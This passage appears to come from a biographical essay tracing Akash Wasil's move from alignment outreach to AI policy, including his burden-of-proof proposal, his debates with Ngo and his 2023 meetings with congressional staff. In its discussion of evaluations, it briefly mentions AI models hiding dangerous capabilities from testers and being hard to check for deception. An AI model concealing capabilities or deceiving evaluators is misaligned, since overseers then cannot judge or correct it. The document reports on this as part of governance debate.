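Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, worried that mass advocacy would damage the judgement and honesty of the people doing it. *Ways to buy time* quotes him as saying that earlier outreach had led people to distort alignment arguments to fit into machine learning papers. Some readers then came away believing that OpenAI's language models were already aligned. The authors agreed with many of his concerns. They wrote that people should understand these concerns deeply before starting such work, and must be able to notice when it is making them think less clearly.

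This is a large concession, because if the work is safe only for people with that much self-awareness, it is hard to see how 90 researchers could take it up quickly. Larsen and colleagues partly answered this by saying that grounding alignment arguments in experiments requires little more than technical skill. Shah's comments on misleading demonstrations suggest that even this work carries some risk.

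Clarke also argued that an alignment researcher who gets nowhere has done no more harm than someone who spent the time building websites, but that clumsy outreach can make AI researchers less willing to cooperate later. Another commenter, RobertM, replied that technical work could backfire too, because projects that began with alignment in mind had often ended up advancing AI capabilities.

Larsen thought the best argument against buying time was that slowing the more careful companies could let a less careful one build AGI first. The authors guessed that the careful companies were more than six months ahead. They accepted some of this risk because they thought most of the danger came from having no solution to alignment, whichever company built AGI first.

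In January 2023, Wasil moderated a discussion between Larsen and John Wentworth about the plan. Wentworth said the post made him picture people running around spreading the word at random. He compared this to selling hospital software through magazine advertisements instead of finding out who at each hospital decides what to buy. He thought most of the value lay in working out who needed to make which decisions, and then talking to them. Larsen fully agreed, but thought wider outreach could still help at a company as small as OpenAI, which he believed had about a hundred employees. He imagined a junior employee who notices a model's abilities rising dangerously fast, stops the training run and alerts the leadership.

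Wentworth doubted that companies of that size act sensibly even when their staff do, and he expected teams to game any safety test they had to pass before a release. As an example of persuasion going wrong, he cited Elon Musk, who was one of the first famous people to become convinced of the danger from AI and responded by helping to fund OpenAI.

Jan Kulveit objected that the post read like AI governance and strategy "reinvented under a different name", with no apparent effort to learn what people in those fields already knew. He added that anyone the post easily persuaded to switch was probably a poor fit for the work. The authors had admitted that they knew few people in governance and had thought even less about government. One reply defended them, arguing that the field was still confused and that much of its writing was really political advocacy. Mau suggested a compromise of at least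 ten hours of reading and ten of conversation, covering subjects such as the chip supply chain, antitrust law and how governments work.

Mau's other criticism was that nearly all the authors' examples involved researchers and AI companies. Antitrust law might prevent those companies from agreeing to slow down, and only a government could change the law or restrain a company that refused to cooperate. This criticism was the most relevant to what Wasil did next, as he was meeting congressional staff within a year.

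## How did his work move to policy?

Wasil moved into policy over about eight months, and he has publicly explained only the last part of that move. The November 2022 posts on buying time largely left out governments. By March 2023 he was talking to people working on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and company policies that shape how AI is built and used. By June he was meeting congressional staff.

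Wasil describes this move in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a LessWrong dialogue from December 2023. It begins in March of that year, when he started working on governance projects at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit. One was to help CAIS answer a request for comments on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency. This made him think about which part of the government could oversee the most advanced AI systems and what information it would need. He then began to wonder how policymakers would react to his ideas.

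The order of events suggests that the posts on buying time and the complaint that they overlooked governments both influenced him, but the dialogue mentions neither.

### Advice for newcomers to governance

On 3 March 2023, Wasil published a guide to the gaps in AI governance, based on one-to-one conversations with several people in the field. He warned that his method was not rigorous and that the guide probably favoured work he already valued.

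| Area | Main question | People it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations | Can tests show whether a model is dangerous? | Engineers, people who understood alignment well, and people who had put agreements into practice |
| Compute governance | Can governments regulate AI through the computing power it needs? | Technical people, especially those who knew hardware, and people who understood regulation |
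| Security | Can AI companies protect themselves from theft and hacking, including by AI? | Security professionals, and generalists willing to retrain |
| Publication and model sharing | What should companies publish, and who should get access to their models? | People from fields with similar dilemmas, such as biology and nuclear technology, and generalist researchers |
| Communication | How can policymakers and industry leaders come to understand the risks? | Good communicators, and people with policy experience |

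Many of these openings suited the technical readers he already had, but his advice on how to start was more cautious than before. He had encouraged alignment newcomers to write down their own ideas before hearing everyone else's, but he told governance newcomers to speak to professionals before "jumping in" and to be wary of acting alone. The difference is reasonable, because writing down a poor idea about alignment does little harm, while a bad meeting with a policymaker can make the next one harder to get.

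### Who should have to prove what?

On 25 April, Wasil made a policy proposal of his own in *Shifting the burden of proof*. He argued that AI companies should have to show that their models are safe, and that a government or government-approved body should review the evidence. He objected to an assumption he had noticed among people working on evaluations that a model counts as safe if independent testers find nothing wrong with it.

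If testers spent a month with a model and found no dangerous behaviour, the company could release it under the approach Wasil criticised. His approach would still require the company to give a positive reason to believe the model was safe, such as evidence that the tests would have caught a problem.

He gave three main reasons. First, if a dangerous model got through, humanity could be destroyed or permanently lose control of its future, whereas too much caution would delay the benefits of safe AI by years or decades. Second, tests might miss the danger, especially if a model had an incentive to hide it. Third, the companies would have more money, expertise and access than any outside auditor. Wasil compared his proposal to drug regulation, in which a manufacturer must test a drug and get approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it.

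Most of the commenters' objections were about how this would work:

- **The model for the regulator:** One reader thought the FDA had often kept safe and effective medicines from patients, and suggested aviation as a better model. Another replied that an AI regulator would face the FDA's problem, since people would blame it both for approving too much and for approving too little.
- **Who would build AI first:** One reader had the same worry about strict rules that Larsen had about buying time, which was that they might hold back only the more responsible companies.
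- **What the tests would measure:** A reader cited the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who thought that detecting deception in a model might be harder than training one that was not deceptive. A regulator that settled on the wrong test could therefore give companies little reason to work on the real problem.
- **Whether anyone could comply:** One critic argued that since nobody knew how to prove an AI system safe, the rule would ban AI development if taken literally. If regulators interpreted it loosely, they might demand 6,000 pages of paperwork that only large companies could produce, or proof of something narrow, such as that a model never outputs a racial slur.

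Wasil replied that regulating AI in this way was quite different from banning it, and that regulators should be flexible about evidence. They could, for instance, accept an argument based on how a company had trained its model. But his example of convincing evidence was a full or nearly full understanding of how a model makes decisions, which no developer had. He also wrote that people should err on the side of caution until companies could prove their models safe. For the most advanced models of 2023, that would have meant something close to a halt. A halt would have gained a great deal of time, but only if a government had been willing to impose it.

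He seems to have seen the gap, since in another comment that year he asked for case studies of industries that set safety standards while people were still confused about what safety required.

Wasil returned to the principle in the paper *Affirmative safety* (2024), which argues that standards for advanced AI should draw on risk management and emergency preparedness. The paper points out that the burden of proof already falls on the developer or manufacturer in high-risk industries with mature risk management. The case therefore depended less on the FDA than before. By then there were also potential regulators, since the US and UK AI safety institutes and China's internet regulator had started work on standards and evaluations.

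### Proposals or political support?

In 2023, Wasil also disagreed with Richard Ngo, whose research exercises beginners had been using the year before, about what was holding AI governance back. Ngo thought the field mainly lacked good, concrete proposals. He expected any lack of public support to resolve mostly on its own as companies released more powerful systems.

Wasil thought governance needed both, but he was keener on raising awareness and winning political support. Few people were doing that work, some governance professionals he trusted considered it the higher priority, and the kinds of regulation he favoured would need a lot of political will.

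Ngo replied that campaigners could not build support for a demand as vague as making companies pass evaluations, and would have to describe the evaluations. He added that progress in AI had just created a huge amount of political will "for free", and the best anyone had done with it was to call for a six-month pause, which he considered deeply flawed. In his career advice, he similarly wrote that telling AI companies to care more about safety seldom worked, but they often agreed to a specific request that came with the steps needed and a person ready to lead the work.

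In response, Wasil set out four levels of detail:

1. A goal with no plan, such as avoiding unaligned AGI.
2. A goal with some vague ideas, such as evaluations or the monitoring of computing power.
3. A policy with some details unsettled, such as licences for models above a size still to be decided.
4. A proposal ready for debate, with the threshold chosen and the forms drafted.

Ngo seemed to want the third or fourth level before campaigning began. Wasil thought the second was often enough, because many laws are vague and leave an agency to work out the details. He also expected campaigning to bring in people who knew how to turn ideas into rules. He thought that spring's political will had gone to waste partly because the field had so few relationships with the people who mattered.

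Wasil was more enthusiastic than Ngo about a six-month pause, provided it applied to every leading developer, at least in the United States. He was less sure about a pause that only a few companies joined, so he had begun to rely on government enforcement.

### The meetings in Congress

Before going to Washington, Wasil consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance. Most had never spoken to a congressional staffer, and many told him the work was important and neglected. One fairly prominent person explicitly told him not to do it. Wasil then asked for and received permission from CAIS, but he stressed that the trip was his own idea.

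He had done little policy work before, so he sought advice from people with experience, read books about Congress, and practised on policymakers he already knew. He then sent a short mass email to staffers who handled technology policy, mentioning CAIS and its response to the NTIA. In May and June 2023, he had about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. Most were with legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director.

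Wasil usually opened by introducing CAIS and saying that he worked on global security risks from advanced AI. He then outlined his ideas for regulation and waited for questions. After CAIS published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which he had helped draft, he mentioned that too.

Staff knew little about AI and were eager to learn. Some asked what a large language model was, or how many companies were building the most advanced systems. Others asked about deepfakes, or how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. Few dismissed extinction as science fiction, though he had expected them to. Many were glad that someone was working on the problem but had no plans to work on it themselves. About one office in ten was thinking of introducing a bill or playing a central part in someone else's.

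Many staffers asked Wasil for draft legislation, especially for the licensing system he was proposing, and he had none. This supports Ngo's side of the argument, and Wasil later said he should have brought a draft because having one makes people take a visitor more seriously. But he also thought most of the trip's value came from finding sympathetic staffers and getting to know them, which fits his own side. He counted about four who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with a bill, or roughly one for every 15 meetings.

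A May 2024 copy of the dialogue, under the name Akash, includes details missing from the current version. The four staffers were one Republican and three Democrats. Wasil introduced several of the people he had met to Thomas Larsen, his co-author on the buying-time posts, who was starting the Center for AI Policy. Wasil also helped the organisation draft legislation. The trip's most tangible result was therefore probably the contacts it gave Larsen's organisation.

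The older copy also reports rumours that Wasil had acted without consulting others. He thought these were unfair, but regretted not circulating a document that explained his reasoning and listed the people he had consulted.

His other regrets were mostly practical. He thought the response to the NTIA, at more than 20 pages, should have been much shorter, and he wished he had had business cards and a one-page summary from the start. He also wished he had said more about losing control of AI, which he had listed among other dangers but rarely emphasised. He found that the culture among AI safety people in Washington discouraged him from saying directly what he believed. Oliver Habryka had warned in 2022 that outreach could have this kind of effect on the people doing it.

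Wasil concluded that Congress was unusually open to new ideas about AI but that getting it to pass anything was very hard. He thought people overestimated how much was happening behind the scenes. He also thought that caring about extinction risk was no longer enough, and he wanted people to say publicly which policies they supported.

### What commenters doubted

The most detailed criticism came from a reader who had tried to work on AI policy in Washington in 2018. The reader was grateful for the account but noticed that it never mentioned committees or their chairs, who control much of what Congress does. The reader argued that the members with the least power are the easiest to meet, that their staff are good at making visitors feel heard, and that lobbyists write many of the bills.

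Wasil agreed that committees were extremely important. A bill normally has to pass at least one committee before the full House or Senate can vote on it, and the chair decides which bills the committee discusses. He thought one to three committees in each chamber might receive an AI bill, and that the bill would need a member there willing to champion it. So the value of his four allies would depend a good deal on whom they worked for.

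Wasil had already admitted that politeness made the meetings hard to judge, since no staffer would tell a visitor that he had wasted their time. The better evidence is that a few staffers sent him drafts or introduced him to colleagues, and he met two members of Congress this way. Politeness alone would not explain these responses, but they don't show that the meetings changed a law.

Another reader was astonished that so few people in AI governance had spoken to policymakers. Wasil explained that most of them did research, and he thought the field still did too much research and too little outreach. He also complained that published proposals had not become much more concrete, because writing a bill means committing to an answer and settling dull questions such as which agency should do what. By then he wanted much the same thing as Ngo.

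### From 2024 onwards

In November 2022, one of Wasil's suggestions was to support the safety teams inside AI companies. But in April 2024, he called on staff at those companies to consider moving to government and policy work.

That summer he supervised research fellows on the ERA AI Fellowship in Cambridge. After discussing their projects with about six of them, he published the advice he kept repeating. In 2022, by contrast, he had written mainly for people who were unlikely to find a supervisor.

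He also co-wrote a paper summarising ways to verify whether countries are keeping to international AI agreements. Several of its authors planned further work on the subject, and at least two other groups were preparing reports. Verification matters to the argument for slowing down because a government is unlikely to hold back its companies if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

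Around the end of 2024, Wasil added a comment to the dialogue saying that policymakers no longer needed to hear that AI mattered for national security. Instead, he recommended explaining specific dangers, especially misalignment, and bringing draft legislation or requests for particular agencies. He said Washington usually responds to a dangerous new technology by making sure America develops it first. He thought this would fail with AI, mainly because a misaligned system would be dangerous whoever built it. He also advised people to argue from American interests, since US officials would judge any international agreement on that basis.

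In other comments from about this time, he suggested that a single government-led project to build AGI might be better than the race between companies, partly because it could more easily pause to investigate a warning sign. One commenter predicted in reply that such a project would mostly subsidise industry and create momentum that was hard to stop. He also pointed out that someone else's plan for making advanced AI safe assumed governments would not react in time, and so left out work that might help them do so.

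Little is public about his role or his published work in 2025 and 2026.
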